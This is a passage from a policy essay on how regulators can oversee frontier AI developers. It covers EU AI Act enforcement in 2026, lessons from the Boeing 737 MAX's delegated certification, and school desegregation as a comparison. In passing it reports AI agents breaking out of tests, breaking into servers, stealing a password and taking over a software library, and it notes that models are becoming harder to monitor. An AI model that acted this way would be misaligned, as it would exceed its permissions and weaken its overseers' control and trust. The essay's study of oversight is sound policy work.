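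Signatories also organise their own internal checks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who will oversee risk, own it, support and monitor its management, and provide assurance that the arrangements work. The assurance role is close to the internal audit function that Schuett recommended. The overall design resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, since the companies write the rules and the AI Office reads them.

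Signatories to the Code also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable because there are so few capable evaluators, but the developer runs the search, and one that offered poor terms might attract no suitable applicants.

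After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards, unless it qualifies as similarly safe. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith.

Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories to the Code. In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses to sign must still show in some other way that it meets the same duties under the Act, and the Commission can use the same powers against it. Signing has some advantages, since the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

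### From the first requests to November

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th. One set of requests asked leading developers about their models' security, their use of external evaluators and their monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer that ignores one or gives a misleading answer can be fined under Article 101.

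DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies had answered by 9 November and that the Commission was still analysing the replies. Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

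ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained the second round of questions by saying she still lacked an overall picture, even though both companies had sent the AI Office incident reports. She said the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

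Undetected incidents are the hardest problem for a regulator with strong legal powers. The Commission can require OpenAI to say how many times its agents broke out of a test, but OpenAI can count only the cases it has found. If it has searched half its logs, a truthful answer may be half the real number.

By late November 2026 the Commission had not announced an evaluation of a model under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine. Euronews had described it in October as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but in November Virkkunen was still saying that investigations could follow the requests. The Commission had threatened stronger action in September, when a spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

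The caution is partly deliberate. The European Commission calls informal technical discussions with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for when those discussions are not enough. Less than four months is also a short time in EU enforcement, where competition cases often take years. But until the Commission has demanded access to a model, nobody can know how a developer would respond or how well the Commission's staff would use that access.

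Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

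### Britain's access by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, but in the spring of 2026 it had more access than the Commission. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos Preview directly. The Commission still had no access after four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

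This shows that a public body can get access to an important model without compulsory powers. It does not show that agreement works better than compulsion, because the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August. Developers benefit from the British arrangement because the institute's specialists can find flaws before criminals do, and government experts know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't.

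The institute can also test models before release, when a developer still has time to fix them and the Commission's authority is less certain. But the developer decides which model to provide, how much access to give and for how long. If a test went badly, the developer could give the institute less access next time. It could not lawfully restrict the Commission's access in this way for a model that it sells in Europe.

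If the Commission demanded the weights of a new model and the developer thought the risk of a leak was too great, the developer might launch in America and delay the European release while it argued about security. European customers would be annoyed with both the developer and the Commission. The Commission's bargaining power therefore depends on how much the developer wants European revenue and how long European businesses will tolerate going without the best models.

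The AI Office should seek British-style agreements for early testing and use Article 92 only for developers that refuse. Developers will probably offer the Office better terms because it has this power, even if it rarely has to use it.

### What a legal order can obtain

Compulsion works better for giving access than for the other five tasks that make up oversight. The Commission can specify what it needs and will usually notice if an interface does not work or a file is missing. It still has to check that it received the right model, because a developer could supply a version with extra safeguards or an older checkpoint. The Commission's experts could reduce this risk by asking the model they were given and the one customers use the same questions, but they cannot do this for an internal model, which has no public copy.

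Compulsion also helps with disclosure. A company that knows about an incident and lies to the Commission risks a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover, far more than the $1 million maximum in California. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This makes a lie more likely to come out.

Detecting problems is different, because the Commission can order a company to search but cannot make it search well. The word "negligently" in Article 101 helps here, because a developer that gave the Commission a low number of incidents only because it had never looked could not simply plead ignorance. The Commission could argue that a company selling agents that break into computers was negligent not to check its logs. This argument is untested, but if it succeeded, developers would have much less to gain from not looking.

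The Code requires signatories to keep records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years. These records might include a test report and the decision to accept its result, but not necessarily every command an agent ran. The Commission generally has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each formal request restarts the period, up to ten years in total. In the invented case of the stolen password, the company deleted its logs after thirty days, so the Commission could still have the right to fine it years after the evidence was gone. An explicit rule on agents' logs would preserve more evidence than a larger fine would.

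Merely formal compliance with an order is most likely when the Commission needs an explanation. Suppose it asks for every security alert connected with an agent, and the company sends a complete set of 60,000 genuine alerts. Nobody mentions that the security team always ignores one common type of alert, which is the type that matters here. A cooperative engineer would have said so at the start. The Commission could ask about it later, but only if it suspected the omission.

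EU law may also allow developers to refuse to answer some questions. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could compel a company to produce documents and facts, but not to give answers that amounted to admitting an infringement. A similar limit would probably apply to AI developers. This protection is fair, but it would make it harder for the Commission to compel an answer to "why did your managers let the run continue?" than to "when did they learn of the alert?"

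The Act does give developers some reason to cooperate. Before demanding access or corrective measures, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its tests and safeguards. If the developer then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A company that explains itself well may therefore get a remedy it finds acceptable, but it still has little reason to disclose another problem that nobody has raised.

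The Commission can act on the findings by stopping a model's sale in Europe. This depends on the developer's compliance, though not on its understanding or agreement, since the penalty for ignoring a request under Article 93 is a fine. Retraining the model so that it no longer breaks into servers requires the developer's engineers, and only an evaluation can show whether the retraining worked. Neither stopping sales nor retraining necessarily affects how the company uses the same model internally.

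These powers take time to use. Eleven weeks after the first requests, the Commission was still reading the answers, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over within three days. The Commission must also give a developer at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before fining it. That is fair to the developer, and tolerable when the Commission is examining last year's safety tests. During a live incident, however, the company's own staff remain essential because the Commission could not obtain and understand the records fast enough.

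### Should public bodies test the models themselves?

The best argument for direct public testing is that government can observe what a model does instead of relying on the developer's claims. If a company says its model cannot help someone attack a power station, government testers can try to get that help from it. They can choose questions that the company has not seen, repeat tests that gave surprising results and study a risk that would be expensive for the company to find. They also don't need the company's permission to tell other parts of government what they learned, though EU law requires them to protect trade secrets.

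The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These environments should reduce the risk of leaks and make it harder for a developer to watch the tests.

Staff will be harder to find than computers. METR's study of research at Anthropic took 27.5 person-weeks to answer one main question. To study ten questions of similar difficulty for each of 20 models a year, the AI Office would need 5,500 person-weeks, or about 120 people working 46 weeks each. That excludes managers, security staff and the engineers who keep the systems running. Many model tests would take less time than METR's study, and an incident investigation might take more. But the result is consistent with Stein and colleagues' estimate that public bodies might need hundreds of people.

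The EU would have to recruit from the same small group of people that developers and private evaluators want to hire, and it would usually pay them less. It could share tests with Britain and other countries, and hire outside experts for difficult cases. It could also concentrate on the few models with the most dangerous abilities. A small team that knew one subject well, such as cyberattacks, would probably be more useful than a large one running standard tests that developers had already run.

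Even a large team of testers would still need records and witnesses to find out what a company's managers knew.

### Evidence that needs no developer's consent

Regulators depend much less on the developer for access to an open-weight model, because its weights are published and anyone can download it, inspect it, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Public testers can also practise on these models before they are given more dangerous ones. But the best closed models are usually more capable, and one company's model may not share the flaws found in another's. A serious finding about an open-weight model is also almost impossible to act on, because the Commission cannot recall copies that thousands of people have saved.

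Companies that rent out computers know who is using large numbers of chips, for how long and at what cost. Their records could help the Commission check a developer's statement about the size of a training run, and the companies could cut off access to the machines in an emergency. They would know much less about what the model was doing, and customers may encrypt their data. Article 91 covers developers of models, so the Commission would need another legal basis to demand records from a company that only supplied the computers. Some large suppliers are also poorly placed to check developers independently, because Google and Microsoft develop models themselves, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic.

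When an agent attacks someone outside the company, the victim is often a better source than the developer, as the logs of Hugging Face and Services Australia showed. EU cybersecurity law already requires many hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to send national authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The AI Office could ask those authorities to look for signs of AI agents and compare the cases with the developers' reports.

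The comparison could also give a rough answer to Virkkunen's question about the total. Suppose developers report 40 break-ins in Europe in a year, victims report 20, and ten cases appear on both lists. The victims reported ten of the developers' 40 cases, or a quarter. If they reported the same share of all break-ins, the total was about 80. The two lists together contain 50, so another 30 would be on neither list. The true total would probably be higher, because attacks that are easy to detect are more likely to appear on both lists.

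This method would fail for incidents that have no outside victim, such as the agents' takeover of OpenAI's software library in June. It would also work poorly if most victims, unlike Hugging Face, could not tell an AI agent from a human intruder. Sharing the technical signs of known attacks with companies and public agencies would help them recognise later ones, and developers are best placed to supply those signs.

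## Boeing staff acting for the regulator on the 737 MAX

The European Commission would need a large staff to test every important AI model itself, and it may never manage to hire one. American aviation officials faced a similar shortage decades ago and appointed manufacturers' own engineers to check designs on the government's behalf. This practice, called delegation, is the reverse of embedded evaluation because the checkers are company employees who also work for the regulator.

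The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented failure of delegation. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of several danger signs and had not passed them on. But Boeing also misled FAA officials about a decision the FAA had never delegated, and ending delegation would not have prevented that.

### Why the FAA relies on manufacturers' staff

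The FAA must approve the design of every American airliner before an airline can fly it. Approval requires many separate findings that a part or system meets a rule. The manufacturer's engineers often understand the part best. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. Delegating the work to the manufacturer's staff also spares manufacturers from waiting for an FAA official to be available.

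*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes how certification work was meant to be divided. Company employees would approve familiar, low-risk designs, and FAA engineers would keep approval of novel and safety-critical ones. The FAA would then review the delegated work according to risk and decide whether to issue the certificate.

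The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each had a contact at the agency. Under a programme it created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, it authorised companies instead. Boeing could now choose and manage its own representatives, who numbered about 1,500. Boeing managers and advisers also became intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's engineers. This left the FAA's engineers with fewer questions to answer, but made it harder for a worried representative to reach one.

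An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. But the old check was slow. In one case, the FAA took more than three years to drop an engineer after it became concerned about the engineer's work.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the findings of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation regulators. They found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That was one engineer for about every 62 Boeing representatives.

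In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. That share was not unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. But the FAA also let Boeing's representatives accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show that it meets the rules. The international reviewers did not think this was common elsewhere. Boeing's staff therefore sometimes approved the method of checking as well as the result.

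### What the safety record can prove

Defenders of delegation point to how safe flying became while the FAA relied on it. In August 2018 the agency reported that deaths per passenger in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018 American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights.

This is good evidence that a country can delegate most certification work and still have very safe air travel. It is weaker evidence for the 2005 programme, because many aircraft flying in those years had designs the FAA had approved earlier. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve some of the credit. The figures cover only American airlines, so they leave out both MAX crashes, which involved Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

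The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that Boeing developed two airliners under the new programme, the 787 and the MAX, and that the FAA had to ground both. It grounded the 787 in 2013 after batteries caught fire or smoked on two aircraft. The two groundings are more relevant to the new programme than the long record before it, even though two designs are too few to condemn the programme and nobody died in the 787 battery incidents.

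### How MCAS became more powerful

In 2011, Boeing was struggling to compete with a more efficient Airbus plane. It thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it chose to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the larger engines had to go further forward and higher up. In some manoeuvres they made the nose tend to rise, which can cause the wings to lose lift (a stall).

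Boeing's answer was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only if a separate measurement showed that the aircraft was turning or climbing sharply. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the requirement for a separate measurement, so one faulty sensor could set MCAS off. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot corrected it, moving the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees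 each time. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic | Boeing found no record of sharing the documents that reported this; at least four representatives knew |
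| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, since a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative approved the plan; the committee has no evidence that he or she told the FAA |
| December 2015 | A representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful MCAS | FAA test pilots knew, but the FAA's Boeing office and its pilot-training specialists did not |
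| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, which colleagues discounted | Nothing |

The safety of MCAS depended on an assumption in FAA guidance that pilots would respond to such a problem within four seconds, which the 2012 result contradicted. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, or even from some airlines, but found that the company downplayed the system and concealed its existence from MAX pilots.

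The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance entry did not mention cutting the power. The next day, a different crew flying the same aircraft counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

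By then the FAA knew about MCAS. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. FAA officials let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. They made that decision themselves and knew the main facts, so neither delegation nor concealment explains it. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

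### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing paid and supervised its representatives, who were supposed to put the FAA's interests first. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The international reviewers also found signs of undue pressure, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

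It is harder to show that pressure kept anyone quiet about MCAS. The representatives who had doubts raised them in writing inside Boeing, and their colleagues explained them away. FAA rules did not require representatives to report a concern that a colleague had apparently answered. A representative might have said nothing to the FAA out of fear, or because they thought their job was only to confirm that the design met the rules, and it appeared to. Protection from retaliation would address the fear, but a representative who sees the job narrowly needs a rule specifying which doubts to report.

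If the FAA had not delegated the job, its own engineer would have had no Boeing manager to fear and might well have insisted on an answer about the single sensor. But the FAA had too few people for this. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the reviewers found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the MAX. An FAA engineer would also have needed Boeing to mention the 2012 simulator test, which Boeing had no duty to do.

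Government employees also come under pressure. FAA managers overruled agency specialists who wanted better lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service said that pressure from industry or others was perceived to interfere with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply, but the result suggests that manufacturers may influence officials' approvals too.

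### Concealment from the officials who decided on training

The FAA had kept for itself the decision on how much training pilots needed to move from the older 737 to the MAX. Its specialists in the Aircraft Evaluation Group made that decision. Boeing badly wanted to avoid a requirement for simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA imposed one. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft with an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million with this one customer.

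On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the group to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The group agreed, still believing that MCAS activated only in rare conditions at high speed. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. By Boeing's account, the chief technical pilot discovered in a simulator in November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but neither man corrected the error. The group then left MCAS out of its training report, and pilots around the world flew the MAX without knowing the system existed.

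In a statement reported by Inside Defense, Boeing stressed that the case rested on the conduct of two former employees. That account conveniently leaves out that many other people at Boeing knew about the redesign, and that the company had given its staff strong reasons not to draw attention to it. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat.

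Ending delegation would have done little about this, because the officials made the decision themselves and got it wrong by relying on Boeing for the facts. It might have helped indirectly if FAA engineers had then analysed MCAS themselves and told the officials about the redesign. But the FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign and did not tell the officials. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the international reviewers also concluded that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately.

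The remedies for concealment are a duty to disclose, a second source of information and a penalty large enough to deter it. According to WTTW News' *Justice Department Reaches Deal to Allow Boeing to Avoid Prosecution* (2025), Boeing's 2021 settlement came to $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million was a fine. That was less than Boeing might have had to give Southwest. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the case that November.

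### Repairs since 2020

Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several provisions address the pressure on representatives. The FAA must approve each representative a manufacturer selects and give them an adviser at the agency. A manufacturer may not stop its representatives from talking to the FAA, and managers who interfere with their work can be fined. The Act also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

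Other provisions deal with missing information. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move important flight controls without a pilot's command, including how the system can fail. The FAA must usually check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings that depend on those assumptions. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to disclose how MCAS worked, and the FAA would have had reason to ask whether pilots responded in four seconds.

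Boeing still pays the representatives. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised how the representatives were managed, which reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect their pay and layoff ranking.

The FAA also took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It did this for new MAX aircraft in November 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of this power, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

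This withdrawal was a response to how Boeing built aircraft, not to the fault in MCAS, which was in the design that the FAA had approved. An inspector comparing the Lion Air jet with that design would have found that MCAS matched it. FAA inspectors also did not catch every building fault after the withdrawal. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA had by then been issuing every MAX certificate itself for four years, but its inspectors could not see behind the cabin wall to check the bolts, and Boeing had made no record of removing the panel.

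### What AI regulators could copy

An AI regulator could appoint a developer's safety staff to confirm, on its behalf, that the company had run its tests and met its commitments. To apply the lessons of the MAX, the regulator should appoint people individually and let them keep the appointment if they move to another developer, so that their careers depend less on one employer. It should also give each of them an official they can call without asking a manager.

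The regulator should decide at the start which tasks it will keep, because pressure to delegate more grows as a launch approaches. On the MAX, the FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated it to Boeing.

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer skip outside testing of a model that is at least as safe as one already tested. Developers therefore have an incentive to describe a new model as a modest update, and a similar incentive led Boeing to call MCAS an addition to an old system. A regulator should decide for itself whether the new model is at least as safe. It should also require new tests when a developer changes a model after testing, for example by giving an agent access to more tools, just as Boeing should have analysed MCAS again when it made the system more powerful.

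Finally, representatives should have to report evidence against the company's safety case even if the model passes every required test. At OpenAI, this requirement could have covered the alert of 27 June 2026.

### Standards and the power to refuse

Boeing's representatives had detailed rules to apply. The FAA specified how smoothly the controls must respond near a stall, for example, and anyone could compare a pilot's ten-second reaction with the four seconds in the FAA's guidance. No regulator has set an equivalent figure for how often an AI agent may ignore an instruction. A developer's employee acting for the regulator would mostly judge whether their employer had followed a safety framework the company wrote itself.

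Settled standards did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, and both Boeing and the FAA said the plane had complied with the regulations. But the standards made it possible to show afterwards which assumption had been wrong. Without such standards, a representative and a manager who disagreed about a model's safety would have no agreed way to resolve the dispute, and the manager would usually win.

The FAA could also refuse approval. Boeing could not deliver a MAX to an airline without FAA certification, so a representative who withheld approval could delay the whole programme. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, until Boeing had weakened MCAS and made it compare both sensors. The FAA also required simulator training. Only Boeing could redesign its software in a reasonable time, which made it an essential implementer of the repair, but it had a strong financial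 reason to do the work. In January 2020 it estimated that the grounding would cost more than $18 billion, over 70 times the fine it later received.

No American law requires a frontier developer to get a regulator's approval before it releases a model or lets its own staff use one. The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but a developer does not need a certificate to release one there. If an AI developer's representative refused to sign, the company could therefore release the model anyway unless a new law made release depend on the signature. Even if release were delayed, the developer could use the model on its own servers for months, whereas an airliner cannot carry passengers until it is certified.

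The FAA also had its own engineers and test pilots who could redo some of the delegated work, though too few of them. A new AI agency might have almost nobody who could tell whether a representative had done good work. It could start by delegating factual questions whose answers it can easily check, such as whether the company ran a test on the same version of the model that it later released. It could keep judgments about danger for itself until it has staff who can recognise when a representative has judged badly.

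## How developers differ from public officials, with school desegregation as the test

Boeing needed the FAA's permission to sell an airliner, whereas the people who run a government can often act without anyone's permission. A constitution can forbid them to jail critics or cancel elections, but the police, soldiers and administrators who would have to enforce the ban work for them. Officials are therefore essential implementers of the limits on their own power.

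### Limits on people with nobody above them

Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, argue that constitutional law has the same weakness that leads sceptics to dismiss international law. A state can force a citizen or a company to obey a statute, but no higher body can force the state to obey its constitution. Lawyers usually answer that courts do this, but Goldsmith and Levinson reply that courts are themselves a branch of the government and control neither its money nor its armed forces. James Madison, who did much to draft the American constitution, called written rights "parchment barriers" because majorities in every state had repeatedly violated them.

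Some obedience is also less impressive than it looks, because a government gives up nothing by obeying a rule against something it has no wish to do. Goldsmith and Levinson point out that the US Supreme Court has seldom opposed the united wishes of a national majority, and that its attempt to do so in the 1930s nearly destroyed the Court.

Yet governments sometimes accept limits they dislike. Popular presidents leave office after two terms, for example. One explanation is that rival institutions protect their own powers, so a president who takes over Congress's powers can expect a fight with Congress. Another is that elections make parties take turns in power, so a party that silences its critics could be silenced in turn after it loses an election.

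The political scientist Barry Weingast adds coordinated public resistance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two groups would each lose 10 if a president cancelled an election. Each would lose 2 by joining a general strike, which would succeed only if both joined. A group should then join if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the other will. A court that declares the cancellation illegal can't stop the president, but it tells both groups at once that the president has crossed a line, which makes each more confident that the other will join.

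Goldsmith and Levinson take no position on how well any of this works. Weingast's mechanism works only if both groups feel threatened. If the government mistreats one group and the other benefits, the group that benefits has little reason to resist. Black Americans in the South in the 1950s were roughly in the position of the mistreated group.

### Leaving desegregation to the school boards

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not segregate pupils by race. *Brown et al. v. Board of Education of Topeka et al* (1955), usually called *Brown II*, dealt with how to carry out that ruling. The Court gave local school authorities "the primary responsibility for elucidating, assessing, and solving these problems" and asked local judges to decide whether the authorities were acting in good faith.

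The practical argument for this was that school boards drew the attendance zones, hired the teachers and ran the buses, and nine judges in Washington could not do that work for thousands of districts. But the same boards had been running the segregated schools, and most of the white voters who elected them wanted segregation to continue.

The Court asked for desegregation with "all deliberate speed". The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights later remarked that the efforts of the next decade were deliberate but not speedy. According to Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist who doubts that courts can bring about social change on their own, only 1.2 per cent of Black pupils in the eleven states of the former Confederacy attended school with white pupils in 1963–64. By 1972–73 the figure was more than 91 per cent. These figures include Black pupils who had only a handful of white schoolmates, so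 they overstate how mixed the schools became.

For the first ten years, officials mostly used their powers to resist. By 1957 Southern states had passed at least 136 laws and constitutional amendments to preserve segregation. Georgia threatened to take away the pensions of police officers who did not enforce its segregation laws. In Arkansas, Governor Orval Faubus defied court orders to admit Black pupils to Central High School in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent troops to escort them in. Faubus won re-election by a landslide in 1958, and in June 1963 only 69 of the 7,700 pupils at the city's formerly white junior and senior high schools were Black.

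Anyone who wanted to force a school board to desegregate had to sue it, one district at a time, and few families could bear the cost or the danger. Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2007) note in *From Brown to Busing* that the legal arm of the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, had helped to bring only 30 cases by 1964. Some judges were no help either. In Dallas, higher courts reversed the local federal court six times in a case that began in 1955 and was still going in 1960.

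Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools in 1959 rather than integrate them. Literary Hub's *How Delayed Desegregation Deprived Black Children of Their Right to Education* describes how the Supreme Court ordered the county to reopen them in 1964, ten years after *Brown*.

### Federal money and stricter court orders

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the Justice Department sue school districts and banned discrimination by anyone who received federal money. A year later Congress greatly increased federal spending on schools, so districts had much more to lose. Cascio and colleagues calculate that the median Southern district could add about 20 per cent to its existing budget by complying. The share of districts with at least one Black pupil in school with white pupils rose from 26 per cent in 1964 to 99 per cent in 1966.

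Many of those districts did very little. In 1965 the federal education department (then part of Health, Education, and Welfare) accepted plans that moved a handful of Black children into white schools. Districts could also offer "freedom of choice", which let any pupil apply to any school. White pupils hardly ever applied to Black schools, and white schools often rejected Black applicants for reasons supposedly unrelated to race.

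The department then raised its demands each year, and in 1968 it told districts to have no identifiably white or Black schools by the autumn of 1969. In *Green v. New Kent County* (1968), the Supreme Court likewise required a district's plan to produce results. In 1971 it approved busing to racially balance schools. By then President Nixon had backed away from cutting off funds, so most of the new pressure came from the courts.

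Historians and economists still disagree about whether the courts or the elected branches did more to desegregate schools. Rosenberg credits Congress and the executive, because *Brown* had changed almost nothing until money was at stake. Others credit the courts, because the deepest changes came after 1968, when court orders were getting tougher even as the Nixon administration eased enforcement.

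The district records that Cascio and colleagues collected partly support each side. In the average district, the share of Black pupils in all-Black schools fell from 99 per cent in 1964 to 5 per cent in 1970, and about half of that fall came before *Green*. But in 1968 about 72 per cent of Black pupils would still have had to change schools for every school to match the racial make-up of its district. By 1970 that share had fallen to 25 per cent. Just under half of the districts never came under a court's supervision.

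In *Paying for Progress* (2009), the same economists tried to isolate the effect of the money. Each district's main grant depended on how many poor children it had and how much its state normally spent per pupil. Two equally poor districts in different states could therefore have different amounts at stake for reasons that had little to do with local attitudes to race. For each extra $100 per pupil at stake in 1966 (in 2007 dollars), the share of districts with under 2 per cent of their Black pupils in desegregated schools fell by about 8 percentage points. Most of the districts that crossed that threshold ended up between 2 and 6 per cent, about the minimum the department required for funding.

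By this estimate, getting an average district past the 2 per cent mark would have taken about $1,200 per pupil, while the average grant was $277. The department had delayed or ended payments to more than a fifth of districts by 1966, so the threat was real. But larger grants had no measurable effect on the average share of Black pupils in desegregated schools. Larger grants did make a district less likely to be under a court order up to 1970, which left the courts with fewer districts to deal with. The estimate covers only the effect of a larger grant in one year, so it can't show how the South would have behaved without any grants.

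The two kinds of pressure also helped each other. The department modelled its 1965 standards on existing court orders, and its tougher later standards may have made it easier for judges to ask for more. *Brown* may also have helped produce the Civil Rights Act by inspiring the protests that led to it, but Rosenberg found the case mentioned on only a few dozen of the many thousands of pages of Senate debate on the Act. The legal historian Michael Klarman also thinks scholars have assumed this influence more often than they have demonstrated it. It seems clear that a court ruling achieved very little when nobody was willing to enforce it. It is harder to say whether money would have worked without the ruling, because Congress never tried it.

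### Officials and developers compared

School boards are a better comparison for AI developers than a president would be, because developers, like school boards, have governments above them that may or may not act. A school board is not quite the kind of official that Goldsmith and Levinson have in mind, since the federal government was always above it. They see no great puzzle in why a region obeys when a national majority insists, but for ten years the national government mostly did not insist.

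| | Southern school boards | Frontier developers | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior enforcer | The federal government, mostly inactive until 1964 | State and national governments, and the EU for models sold there | Developers |
| Removal from office | Voters could remove board members, where boards were elected | Directors can dismiss executives | Boards, if the voters want it |
| Exit | Could close schools but not move them | Can move work abroad or withhold a model | Boards |
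| Profit and competition | Wanted votes and adequate budgets | Want revenue and fear falling behind rivals | Developers, if the penalty is large enough |
| Trade secrets | Almost none | Many, some of them relevant to safety | Boards |
| Protection against searches | Very little | The Fourth Amendment, with exceptions | Boards |
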